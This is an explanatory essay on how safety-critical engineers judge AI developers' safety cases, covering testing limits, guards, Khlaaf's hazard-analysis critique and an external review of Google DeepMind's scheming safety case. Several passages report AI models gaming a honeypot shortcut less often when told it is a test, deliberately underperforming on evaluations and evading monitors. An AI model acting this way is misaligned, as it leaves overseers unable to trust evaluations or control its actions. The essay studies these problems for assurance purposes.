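# How Safety-Critical Engineers Judge AI Developers' Safety Arguments

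## What must be shown before a reactor or an aircraft may run, and why is a clean test record not enough?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In Britain the operator of a nuclear plant or an offshore oil platform must produce one before starting up. Aircraft makers go through a comparable process, with more fixed rules, before an aviation authority lets their aircraft carry passengers. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, have begun to adopt safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds them in the safety policies of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies such models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024.

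Some engineers who assess the safety of reactors and aircraft have examined AI developers' safety arguments and found them weak. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects that AI developers have borrowed her field's terms without its methods, and outside reviewers have found faults in a Google DeepMind safety case. Both criticisms are based on the standard these engineers apply in their own industries.

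### The vocabulary

Engineers use several ordinary words in narrow senses. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as carbon monoxide from a gas boiler building up in a kitchen. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A boiler seal that perishes with age causes a random failure, which affects one boiler at a time, at a rate the maker can estimate from other seals. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in design or specification. If the people who specified the boiler's controller never thought of a blocked flue, every boiler of that model will keep burning when its flue is blocked, even if the boiler is new. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out.

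Safety means that the risks are low enough to accept. The boiler's safety case would be the maker's argument that this model will not poison the household if it is kept in a ventilated room and serviced every year, together with the drawings, test results and analysis that support the argument. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about properties other than safety.

### From following rules to justifying safety

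Under the older, prescriptive way of regulating dangerous machines, an authority specifies, for example, how thick a boiler's plate must be, and an inspector measures it. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to British nuclear licensing in 1965. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in critical software who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, describe the later history in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In the 1970s, practitioners began to require an explicit argument for how the design and the tests together made a plant safe. In the 1990s, they divided the argument into claims, each supported by evidence or by smaller claims.

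The offshore oil industry adopted the method after gas leaked and caught fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Under the earlier prescriptive rules, an operator that obeyed each rule had done its duty, even if nobody had considered how the precautions worked together on that particular platform. Now the operator has to identify what can go wrong and justify its own precautions, and the regulator looks for flaws in the justification.

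Deciding how safe is safe enough is partly a political question. Britain uses the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. Engineers then turn the tolerable risk into a target for each protective function. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four grades of target, called safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 means fewer than one in 100 million. Each level comes with a list of recommended development practices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that specialists still could not agree on what following the practices for a given level proved about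 the finished system.

### Eight steps to an autopilot

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby set out the engineering process for a critical system in eight simplified steps, using an autopilot as their running example.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the people on board, and the sensors with the ways and rates at which they fail.
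2. They state the system requirements as effects on that environment. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, the autopilot must keep the aeroplane within a certain band of height. How it will do so comes later.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. In civil aviation no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
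5. They validate the requirements, which means checking that these eliminate or mitigate every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own: a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay may itself fail. So the analysis goes round again until it settles.
6. They specify how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, who may reopen the requirements.
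7. They build the autopilot and verify that specification and product meet the safety requirements, mainly by code review, automated analysis of the code, and testing. The more critical the system, the more independent the verifiers must be of the developers.
8. They assemble the assurance case, which outsiders can challenge and which an authority can use to decide whether the aeroplane may enter service.

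According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from the seventh step, where programmers make their mistakes. They trace all of the failures to the fifth step, the validation of requirements, and often further back to a poor description of the environment or a missed hazard. They are summarizing the industry's experience and give no tally of accidents, but their example, the Boeing 737 MAX, is a strong one. Boeing fitted it with MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of one faulty sensor. Such software will pass a test against its specification, because the fault is in the specification.

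### The two legs of a nuclear justification

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a two-part justification for software on which a reactor's safety depends. The first part, "production excellence", must show that the supplier followed recognised standards, managed quality and tested the software thoroughly. In the second, "independent confidence-building", people outside the supplier's team examine the finished product, for instance by analysing the final code with other tools and running statistical tests.

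A good production record is not enough to make the case for a new system, as a calculation in Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's classic paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) shows. Suppose a development method has produced an adequate system in each of n projects, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand. The expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next system is inadequate. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

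### What a run of clean tests proves

Independent testing meets limits of its own. Let a system fail on any one trial with probability p, and let the trials be independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound on p, one finds the value at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

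Aviation needs far more than that. US rules require that no catastrophic failure condition be expected during the operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Together, those aeroplanes make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no more than roughly one in a billion per hour. By the same formula, a test would have to run without a failure for 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, to show this.

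Running many copies at once does not make the method practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is 114,155 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with ten thousand.

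They also considered whether engineers could repair each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In the experimental data they used, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times.

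Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result answers a slightly different question: after a period t₀ without failure, what is the chance of a further period t without failure? For an observer who began with no idea of the failure rate, it is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. These figures are compatible with the 3/n bound, which uses a failure rate near the highest consistent with the record. At that rate, a second run of equal length would stay clean only one time in twenty. Littlewood and Strigini instead average over all possible rates, including very low ones. They also showed that a short test can change an assessor's mind very little. An assessor who expects a million hours before failure after a clean 1,000-hour test must essentially have expected a million before the test.

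Yet authorities do certify aircraft, and few crash. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this is possible in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). If scrutiny of the design has left assessors 95% confident that the system contains no faults, conservative Bayesian inference lets n hours without failure support a forecast of about 10n more. Ten thousand hours of failure-free testing can therefore support a forecast for the 100,000 hours that a small fleet might fly in its first year, and that year's experience supports a forecast for the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, accepts this bootstrapping only where it starts from justified confidence of that kind. Bloomfield and Rushby grant him that the estimated chance of failure is higher for early passengers than for later ones, but answer that it is tolerable from the start and then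 falls, in keeping with ALARP.

Faster computers have loosened some of these limits since 1993. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests cheaply, and they denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The doubt is then whether the simulation matches real operating conditions and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong is correct.

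### Two assumptions, and models that recognise tests

That shift matters for AI because running 300,000 prompts through a language model is easy, so developers can run enough trials to meet modest targets. The main obstacle is that all these formulas depend on two assumptions, that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

Tests resemble use only if they are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, in the right proportions. Such a sample is hard to get even for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site. Sampling is harder still for a general-purpose model, because it has no fixed job and some of its users are trying to make it misbehave.

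Engineers have usually been able to defend the assumption that a system behaves the same in testing as in service by ruling out a few known effects, such as errors that accumulate over a long run. The assumption is much harder to defend for current language models. In November 2026 a researcher writing as peralice reported a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. It used a honeypot, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it shows the effect of telling a model about a test, not of the model working it out unaided.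 Still, an assessor who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in the prompt would have underestimated its cheating rate without the line about fivefold.

There are now two probabilities of failure, one under test and one in use. A clean run of n trials puts a bound of 3/n on the probability under test. Bounding the probability in use requires a separate argument that the two are close, and more trials don't supply that argument. OpenAI accepts the general point in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model it released in September. The company wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and listed the model's awareness of evaluations among the limitations. It also found that the model, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

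### Understanding, guards and proof

Engineers therefore ask first for an understanding of the design. The strongest arguments based on that understanding need no statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil reactor might explode like an atomic bomb. The core is designed to hold too little fissile material for that, which settles the matter far better than an estimate that a dangerous arrangement of the fuel is very unlikely. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because no test flight crashed.

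Developers of large AI models mostly cannot take this route at present. Nobody knows in enough detail how a trained model produces its behaviour, so specifying and verifying that behaviour, as in steps 6 and 7 of the autopilot example, is very difficult. A general-purpose model may also be used in almost any product, so its developer can hardly describe the environment or list the hazards. Steps 1 to 5 therefore fall largely to whoever builds the product.

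When engineers do not understand a part, they add a guard, a separate and much simpler component that monitors the part and intervenes when it leaves its safe operating range. A reactor's protection system, for example, checks a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow, against limits that the plant must not cross, and it does not need a detailed model of the core. Engineers can understand the guard thoroughly because it is simple, so the safety of the whole system depends much less on the part they do not understand.

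Guards are difficult to use with AI. A self-driving car's guard has to perceive the road, which itself requires machine learning. A guard also needs an exact definition of what to stop, and nothing can check for bad advice to a patient the way a compiler checks for faulty code. Bloomfield and Rushby looked at company and government frameworks for AI safety in 2024 and found that mitigation consisted of adjusting the model itself, which they likened to a fox guarding the henhouse. OpenAI now runs separate monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have GPT-6 Astra operate software tools, though it reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. To count as a guard in the engineers' sense, a monitor would need much stronger assurance.

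The remaining possibility is mathematical proof. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that it might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood programs, but that it had not yet done so for any. Proofs about ordinary software have since become much easier to produce. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, an earlier landmark, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

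Nothing comparable appears to exist for the behaviour of a large model. A proof needs an exact statement of the property, such as "never writes outside its own memory", and "never deceives its user" is not exact enough. A group of researchers has proposed "Guaranteed Safe AI", which would combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby count this as three of their eight steps. It omits hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most prone to failure. Easier proof may be more useful for the guards, many of which are ordinary software.

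## What does Heidy Khlaaf say AI risk assessment gets wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of AI developers also centres on hazard analysis. She has led safety audits of software for systems ranging from drones to large nuclear plants, according to her AI Now Institute staff profile, *Heidy Khlaaf*. At OpenAI, she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. She later directed the AI assurance team at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, and is now chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research institute that often criticises the large AI companies.

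Khlaaf gave her fullest statement in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written while she was at Trail of Bits. She argued that AI researchers had borrowed terms and techniques from safety and security engineering while losing sight of their purpose. She thought this was dangerous as well as untidy, because the borrowed terms suggest a rigour that the work may lack.

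### Alignment and safety

Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, the degree to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves. In her field, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or property. A system can do what its developers and users intend and still cause harm. For example, a navigation app that sends each driver down the quickest street satisfies its makers and users, but it may also fill the road outside a school with traffic. Engineers would find that problem by looking for hazards, then add a safety requirement to keep through traffic away from the school.

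So a developer who has shown that a model follows its intended values still has to do the hazard analysis. Khlaaf says this is true even if those values include avoiding harm, because complex systems built with good intentions turn out to have hazards that nobody explored.

She also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, but this conflicts with her own definitions. She says safety must deal with failures to carry out the intent, and a coding agent that hides a failed test from its user is both such a failure and a hazard. Feakins and colleagues, who share much of her criticism of developers' methods, treat deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as a hazardous event to be handled within a safety case. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) regret the growing habit of treating AI safety as a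 branch of safety engineering. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which covers alignment as well as the work on bias and privacy that Khlaaf wants developers to take more seriously.

Misalignment therefore belongs on the list of hazards. Khlaaf is right that it is only one of them, and that evidence about it cannot replace evidence about the others.

### Broken parts and bad designs

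Khlaaf criticises a 2020 algorithm-auditing proposal by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues because it drew on safety-critical industries without separating hardware techniques from those meant for whole systems. One hardware technique is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a machine part by part and record how each part can fail, what would follow, and how often to expect it. The frequencies come from measurements such as the mean time between failures.

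The difference matters because software failures are systematic, so engineers could not predict them from records of worn-out parts. A language model can recommend the wrong dose of a drug without any part being broken, so an FMEA of the service might cover a crashed server or a corrupted file and miss the bad advice.

This argument is sound about failure rates but weaker against using FMEA to prompt questions. Khlaaf herself keeps FMEA for component defects, within a broader analysis of the system. For that broader analysis, she recommends starting from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, and adding methods such as systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions among people, software and controls that may each be working properly. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a frontier AI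 scenario and found that it can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss.

### Safety and security

Security specialists use threat modelling to work out who might attack a system and how, so that they can keep its information confidential, intact and available. Khlaaf objects that this protects the system from outside threats, whereas safety means preventing the system from harming the world around it. A chatbot secure against intruders may still give dangerous advice to an ordinary user.

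She applies this to "bug bounties" for AI harms, in which a company pays outsiders to report problems and ranks the reports with a scoring scheme from cybersecurity. She points out that such schemes rate individual vulnerabilities and reveal little about whether the design is sound. Their scores are also subjective. She still accepts that threat modelling can be part of a safety assessment, since an attack on a system can lead to harm, which makes the threat a kind of hazard.

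The term "red teaming" changed meaning when it moved from cybersecurity to AI. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation will detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means probing a model for harmful outputs, which its developers then try to train away. Khlaaf thinks this should be called boundary testing or stress testing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe AI red-teamers as acting like ill-intentioned users, which makes the exercise more adversarial than her comparison allows. But unless the developer's monitoring staff take part, the exercise does not show whether anyone would notice a real attack.

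The new name would also make it clear that nobody has specified an operating range for a general-purpose model. Engineers stress-test a machine by pushing it to the edge of its specified range.

### A domain for the model

Designers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions of use within which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf wants every AI system to have such a domain. She calls the risk of a general model "intractable" to assess without one, because the model has too many applications and each brings its own risks. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

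Her scheme describes a domain under five headings:

- the application, such as health, law or defence;
- the people involved, from those who label the training data to those whom the output affects;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data, the model itself or the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability;
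- the assets at stake, including data, money and equipment.

Assessors combine the headings and list the hazards that each combination suggests. They score each hazard for severity and frequency, choose mitigations, and score it again. The mitigations become safety requirements, and the process repeats until no unacceptable risk remains.

The score, which Khlaaf calls a hazard risk index, combines a number for severity with a letter for frequency. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) through 2 (critical, which includes serious errors affecting many people) and 3 (injury or serious error affecting a few) to 4 (no lasting harm). Frequency runs from A (frequent) through B (probable), C (occasional) and D (remote) to E (improbable). Khlaaf's one scored example is a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin because its training data did not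 properly represent some groups of patients. She scores this 2B. Another assessor might well have chosen 1B, since a missed cancer can kill, so her index has the same subjectivity that she objects to in security scores.

### A worked example

This example is invented, but it uses Khlaaf's headings and scales. A hospital's programmers use an AI coding assistant to build the canteen's online menu and a calculator that sets children's drug doses by weight.

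| | Dose calculator | Canteen menu |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Human health | Catering |
| People | Programmers, nurses, child patients | Programmers, staff, visitors |
| Vector | Code written by the model | Code written by the model |
| Protected characteristics | Age | None identified |
| Assets | Dosing software, patient records | Menu page |
| Hazard | Code reads a weight in pounds as kilograms | Code shows yesterday's prices |
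| Trigger | A record arrives from a clinic that weighs in pounds | Prices change overnight |
| Worst likely effect | Fatal overdose | Small refunds |
| Severity | 1 | 4 |
| Frequency (assumed) | C | C |
| Score | 1C | 4C |

The model and the assumed error rate are the same in both columns, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how the model is used. This is why Khlaaf wants assessors to specify a domain before they assess risk.

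A child of 20 kilograms weighs 44 pounds, so the faulty calculator would prescribe for a child of 44 kilograms. To prevent this, the hospital has a second programmer review each change. It also adds a guard that blocks any dose above the pharmacist's limit for the child's age. Suppose that the assistant makes the error in one change out of 1,000, that the reviewer misses one such error in ten, and that the guard misses one in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the share of changes that still lead to an overdose is

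1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The team might now lower the frequency to D, giving 1D. The severity stays at 1 because an overdose that got past both checks could still kill. The guard might also block an unusually large dose that a child urgently needs. This is a new hazard, so the team has to repeat the assessment.

### Two limits that Khlaaf concedes

That calculation requires numbers that Khlaaf admits are difficult to supply for AI. Large models fail in new and unpredictable ways, so engineers cannot quantify their failures as they do for conventional control systems, and it is hard to say what level of risk is tolerable for a given hazard. She leaves estimating likelihoods outside the scope of her paper.

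She also concedes that static analysis (checking code without running it), formal verification, comprehensive testing and many other techniques that give engineers confidence in software do not transfer to machine-learning models. Those methods depend on engineers being able to work out what a system will do from how they built it. A learning system's design, as she puts it, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". She suggests also examining the training data and its origins, which may reduce the risk but would not show that a model had reached any particular level of reliability.

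Her method is therefore better at ranking hazards than at proving that a system is safe. Ranking still helps the hospital decide where to put a safeguard, because the hospital can see that a dosing error might be fatal even if it doesn't know how often the assistant will make one.

### One model, many uses

The hospital knows what it is building, but the assistant's developer may have millions of customers and know little about most of them. The developer can fairly reply that a general model has no single domain. Khlaaf answers that every intended use needs its own risk assessment, and that insisting on first evaluating general models for all conceivable tasks would be unproductive. This gives the hospital clear instructions but gives the developer less guidance.

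The US regulation that Khlaaf cites in her aviation analogy covers type certificates for engines and propellers as well as whole aircraft. An engine maker has to show that its engine works within stated limits, but does not have to foresee every flight. The aircraft maker must then show that the engine is safe in its aircraft. An AI developer could likewise state the conditions that its evidence covers and give customers what they need for their own assessments.

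The developer could also carry out full hazard analyses of a few representative applications, such as a coding agent with access to live systems and a chatbot that answers medical questions. Each analysis would apply to the rest of its domain only to the extent that real uses resembled the application analyzed. The developer would have to watch for uses that differed, and either forbid them or assess them separately. Some hazards need less application-specific analysis because they persist across a model's uses. For example, a tendency to deceive is undesirable in any application, although the harm it can do depends on what the model has access to.

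With these additions, Khlaaf's argument about domains still holds despite the reply. A developer can say something useful about a general model before knowing all its uses, but the claim that the model is simply "safe" has no definite meaning.

### Safe use of AI

In their two-page position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make a similar case. They observe that as AI makes up more of a system, its builders shift from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", trying to make the model itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think builders should do the opposite. If a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify the harms it might do and work out how dependable it needs to be. They can then surround the untrusted model with guards, so that no single failure causes an accident.

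They call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem". They say training can suppress harmful outputs but will always do so imperfectly, because a model has huge numbers of defects that each show up rarely. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with repairing software one bug at a time.

"Intractable" is a strong word for a position they do not prove, and their advice to "stop trying to align AI models" seems inconsistent with their remark that internal tuning is welcome and necessary. Better models and better guards complement each other. In the hospital example, an assistant that made a tenth as many errors would cut the final risk to a tenth, provided the checks worked as well as before.

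Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is hardest to apply to general assistants that can operate a computer, because correct results are hard to specify and the checker would often have to use AI. They ask that checkers be different in kind from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable, but demonstrating that an AI checker is reliable raises all the difficulties of testing again. The approach works best for tasks whose results ordinary software can check, even if those results were hard to produce.

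### "Safety revisionism" and military use

Khlaaf's argument had become more political by 2025, when she and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, published *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vague substitutes. They argue that these substitutes help speed AI into military use at lower standards of safety.

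One of their examples is the term "safety case", which engineers use for showing that a system meets a risk threshold already set. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, they write, instead uses a safety case to help set the target. They also object that Anthropic aims to show its models will not autonomously "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining those words or attaching a number to them the way engineers do with safety integrity levels.

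Despite some tension, this demand for numbers is compatible with Khlaaf's earlier admission that nobody can quantify how these models fail, because people can decide what failure rate they would accept before anyone can measure it. But setting that threshold doesn't provide the missing evidence of how often the models fail.

Khlaaf and Myers West warn that officials will hear familiar words and assume that a military AI system meets the defence standards behind them. They also object to using general benchmarks as evidence of fitness for war, since skill at solving puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model identifies targets. They cite reports that Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, although such models were known to perform poorly in Arabic. Such errors compound across steps. If a system transcribes a call, translates it and identifies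 the speaker, and is right 90% of the time at each step, it gets all three right only 73% of the time, assuming independent errors.

These examples support Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that armed forces have used AI without adequate testing for the purpose, but they do not show that the AI safety community's vocabulary was the cause. Armies under pressure have other reasons to hurry, and neither author traces any particular decision to a misunderstood term.

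### Khlaaf's later statements

Khlaaf has since applied the same criticism to Anthropic's safety commitments. In 2023 the company said it would delay AI development that might be dangerous. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company announced it would no longer do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that government policy now favoured competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. Khlaaf called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", in comments reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", and that from the start it had worried too much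 about future catastrophes and too little about everyday errors.

Khlaaf is equally sceptical of Anthropic's promise that its Claude model will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon. The company relies on a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she calls the promise a magic trick and security theatre because, if the model never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She is right to ask, as an engineer would, whether the hazard exists at all. But secrets may not be the only danger, since a capable model might help someone find and combine information that is already public.

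In November 2026, Khlaaf told WIRED that real safety concerns should be kept apart from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to the existing discipline of risk assessment, according to a summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. In their 2025 paper, she and Myers West had likewise dismissed worries about autonomous models as speculative and impossible to verify. Part of that dismissal is out of date, because researchers now measure some of the behaviour in question. For example, peralice counted how often Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut. Extinction remains a forecast, but Khlaaf's own index includes a category, 1E, for hazards that are catastrophic and improbable, and assessors who cannot yet estimate likelihoods have no good grounds for leaving extinction off the list. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also regard existential threats as remote, accept that even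 a low probability of one would call for "massive assurance".

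## What did safety engineers find when they examined developers' safety cases?

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind treated scheming as a hazard, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss worries about autonomous models as speculative. Six outside reviewers later examined the argument by the standards of safety-critical engineering. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

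### Google DeepMind's argument

The company did not try to prove that the model was aligned. It argued that even a misaligned Gemini 2.5 Pro would lack the necessary abilities:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need stealth, the ability to act without anyone noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans.
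2. The system would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how its developers run it, and the ability to use that knowledge.
3. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The tests were behavioural evaluations, which record what a model does on chosen tasks but not why it does it. Five covered stealth and eleven covered situational awareness, and all of them used artificial tasks as stand-ins for real sabotage.

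The argument holds if the model lacks either ability, so its strength depends on whether both sets of tests could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have a 10% chance of having overlooked a real ability. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is only 1%. But if a model might deliberately underperform on both, which researchers call sandbagging, that chance could be as high as 10%.

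### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or about four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents. They began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts, so they would not influence one another.

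They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby. It keeps the usual structure of claims supported by smaller claims and evidence, but each step should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step unless refuted. Before the case is complete, the developer must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers may also write a counter-case, a structured argument against the developer's conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby designed the method to encourage scepticism because they regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance.

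Evidence gets the same treatment. Reviewers ask how much more likely a test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without situational awareness would fail a certain test 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.75 times as likely if the model lacks situational awareness, so an assessor who began at even odds should be 83% confident after a failure that the model lacks it. If a model with situational awareness might fail on purpose, and so would fail 80% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.2 and the assessor's confidence to 54%. Barrett and colleagues chose to give verbal grades rather than publish numbers of their own, because they found the probabilities too subjective and the tests too similar to one another.

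### What the safety case left out

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They also could not tell whether the company was vouching for the language model alone or for the model with its tools, memory and monitors. The company said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Google Cloud. A fault in a model that helps write Android can cause harm in far more ways than a fault in one that a few researchers use.

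Google DeepMind described three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. Engineers would also expect a hazard log that records each hazard's causes and severity, an argument that the list of hazards is complete, and a target for reducing each risk. The company published none of these, and the reviewers did not see any unpublished versions that may exist. The reviewers therefore worked out for themselves how harm could occur. In one scenario, a researcher gives an AI agent too much access during a test, and the agent copies passwords and other secrets to an outside server. Stealth would help the agent but isn't essential, because the researcher has already removed the access barrier.

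The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case. Google DeepMind had already raised ten of them, including that AI systems can act faster than their overseers and that commercial pressure may weaken oversight. The company still expected the case to hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the risks these doubts left or explain why they were acceptable. Although it was candid about the doubts, safety engineers consider a case unfinished until its defeaters are answered.

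### How much the tests proved

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, or the kinds of situational awareness the tests measured. They found only weak support for the claims that matter for safety, that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

The choice of tests was part of the problem. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to the company's claim. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, which the reviewers considered weak evidence against the claim.

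Google DeepMind had also tested mainly the language model by itself. The reviewers modeled a realistic deployment with eleven components, only one of which was the language model. The others included memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people in charge. Notes stored from earlier sessions might give a model information about its situation that it could not have worked out in a single test. Software that links many small actions together might produce a harmful result even though no single action would trigger a monitor. The company could address this objection by testing the whole system.

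The reviewers' complaint that Google DeepMind offered no proof against sandbagging, where a model fails tests on purpose, is harder to answer. Tests that only observe behaviour cannot rule it out. The reviewers fault the company for using neither of two methods that could reduce the doubt: training a copy of the model to do as well as it can on the tests, and examining the model's internal workings.

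### Do accidents refute a claim about scheming?

The first step in Google DeepMind's safety case depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

The safety engineers responded with two accidents in which software caused large losses without any skill at deception. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

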